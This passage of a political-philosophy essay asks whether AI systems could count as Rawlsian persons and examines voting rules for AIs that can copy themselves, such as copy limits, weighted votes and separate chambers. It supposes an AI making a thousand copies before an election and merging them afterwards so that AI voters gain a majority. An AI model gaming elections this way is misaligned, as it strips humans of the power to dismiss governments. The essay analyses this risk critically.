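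They argue convincingly that Rawls's theory has this implication, but less convincingly that we should accept it. They call it paternalistic to tell an AI that, because it isn't sentient, its goals cannot be good for it. But paternalism wrongs someone by overriding their view of their own good, and the objector doubts that a non-sentient AI is someone who can be wronged.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any current AI qualifies as an artificial person. They argue that language models can reason well about moral questions but behave too inconsistently, and they call the idea that one could pursue a view of the good over a whole life "presently fanciful". They expect an artificial person to exist only if developers deliberately build one.

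### Why equal persons might need different rights

If developers did build artificial persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses:

- revise Rawls's account by adding a requirement of sentience
- reject it in favour of a theory that takes a side on what persons fundamentally are
- extend to artificial persons the rights that human citizens have
- accept them as persons but rethink what the two kinds of person owe each other

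Lazar and Howells-Whitaker oppose a sentience requirement partly because there is no agreed test for sentience. An AI might be sentient and unable to prove it, and people have long denied that others had the qualities supposedly needed to be a person. Lazar briefly defended rejecting Rawls's account in 2023, but he and Howells-Whitaker now think this would abandon a way of living with deep disagreement just when AI is about to cause more of it.

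They reject extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons, though it looks like the obvious liberal answer, because those rights suit beings who have one body, live one life and die. An artificial person might split into many copies, merge them again or restore itself from a backup, and it would need maintenance rather than medicine. Rawls assumed that citizens were roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and short of resources, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate on fair terms. An artificial person might be able to cooperate fairly without needing to.

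Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore favour rethinking, but do not say what the new arrangement would be. People and artificial persons might share a constitution or live under separate ones, as people in different countries do, and perhaps a human could choose to join the artificial persons' constitution. Different rights for different kinds of person have an ugly history, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar condemn ranking persons by degree of sentience as a caste system. Differences in rights are easier to defend when they meet different needs. Maternity leave meets a need without implying that mothers are worth more than other workers, whereas half a vote would suggest that its holder was worth less.

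### What people would lose if AI systems qualified

People who meet Rawls's threshold would keep their political standing no matter how many AIs also met it, but they could no longer argue that they should rule because only they are persons. They would need another reason for keeping any particular share of power, and self-determination is the most promising. Mill thought the English could reasonably object to being outvoted in an imperial parliament, even with equal votes. People might say the same about a parliament in which AIs held most of the seats. But artificial persons could make the same argument if human voters always outnumbered them.

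Using Rawls's two capacities as the test for political standing also seems strange, because it might admit a machine that feels nothing and exclude a woman with a severe cognitive disability who can suffer and love her family. One could avoid this result by treating the capacities as sufficient but not necessary. An AI could then qualify through its capacities and the woman through her membership of a human society. This seems better than excluding her, but it means accepting that no single property explains everyone's claim.

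### A million voters who double every four months

Giving AIs equal votes would cause trouble even if everyone agreed that they deserved them. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and 1 million AI voters. The number of humans stays the same, while the number of AIs doubles every four months. After two years there are 64 million AI voters, or 39% of the electorate. Four months later there are 128 million, a majority. If the country votes every four years, AIs could cast 1% of the votes at one election and 98% at the next.

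The AIs could achieve this without persuading any humans. Human parents can also raise future voters, but it takes them eighteen years and the children often disagree with them. An AI's copies would start out with all its opinions. It might make a thousand copies the day before an election and merge them the day after. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

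Each human would still have a vote equal to anyone else's. One reader of Forethought suggested that people might notice no difference between a single AI despot and a republic whose citizens were 99% AI. Someone replied that one person has almost no influence in any large democracy. That is true, but human voters together can now dismiss a government, and in the example they lose that power within 28 months.

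Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds that could have stronger claims to resources and influence than people do. One such mind might have a stronger claim than any person, perhaps because it could benefit more from the same resources. Or each might have an ordinary claim, but copying could create an enormous number of them. If digital minds vastly outnumbered people, society would have to give up democracy, change it or let humans become a tiny minority of voters. For resources, Shulman and Bostrom suggest exploring a bargain in which digital minds would get 99.99% and people 0.01%. People might still be very rich, because digital minds could make the economy much larger.

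A person can live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy, but people with only 0.01% of the votes could be outvoted on everything, including the law that guaranteed their 0.01% of the wealth.

### Limits on copying, weighted votes and separate chambers

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that society would have to adapt some rights for digital minds, including the freedom to reproduce. A limit on copying would leave every existing voter with an equal vote. If the law let the AI electorate in the example grow by no more than 4% a year, it would take about 118 years to outnumber the human one. But AI citizens would need the state's permission to reproduce, while human citizens would not. When governments have restricted human reproduction, as China did under its one-child policy, they have used forced abortions and sterilisations. Limiting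 copies might involve nothing so cruel, and there is a better reason for it, because an AI, unlike a human couple, could produce enough new voters to win a parliamentary majority by the next election.

A milder rule would let AIs copy themselves freely but make each copy wait eighteen years for a vote, as a child does. This treats both kinds of citizen alike, but it only postpones the AI majority. Another rule would give one vote to each group of identical copies until its members became different enough to count separately. Somebody would have to examine the copies' minds and decide how different was enough. Identical human twins each get a vote without such an examination, even if they agree about everything.

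Weighted votes would let the number of AIs grow without increasing their power. If AIs together always had 20% of the total vote, each would have about a fifth of a human's vote when they numbered 128 million, and about a tenth four months later. This is the reverse of Mill's proposal, because the extra weight would go to voters who might well be less competent. It also openly gives some persons less say than others. People sometimes accept unequal votes. Malta has roughly ten times as many seats per person as Germany in the European Parliament, and few Germans take this as an insult. But Germans also have their own parliament, so AIs might accept a similar rule more readily if they had one too.

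People and AIs could instead elect separate chambers, with major laws needing the approval of both. Votes within each group would count equally, and neither group could outvote the other. Cyprus tried something similar when it became independent in 1960. Greek and Turkish Cypriots elected their own members of parliament, and a tax law needed a majority of each group's members. The two sides soon failed to agree on taxes, and the arrangement collapsed in violence at the end of 1963. A human chamber could also block every law to protect AIs from mistreatment, which is the kind of neglect Adelstein fears.

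The remedy that compromises equality least is to avoid creating AI systems that would have a claim to vote, since nobody is wronged by never having existed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills to deny legal personhood to AI. They also cite the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026, which opposes both giving AI legal personhood and designing AI that would deserve it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar insist that if an AI did qualify as a person, people could not ignore its claim merely because it was inconvenient. The second demand avoids this problem because no AI would have such a claim, but it works only if every developer complies.

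If developers were to create artificial persons, people would need to settle the voting rules beforehand. Otherwise AI voters would soon be a majority, and any limit on their power would require their consent.
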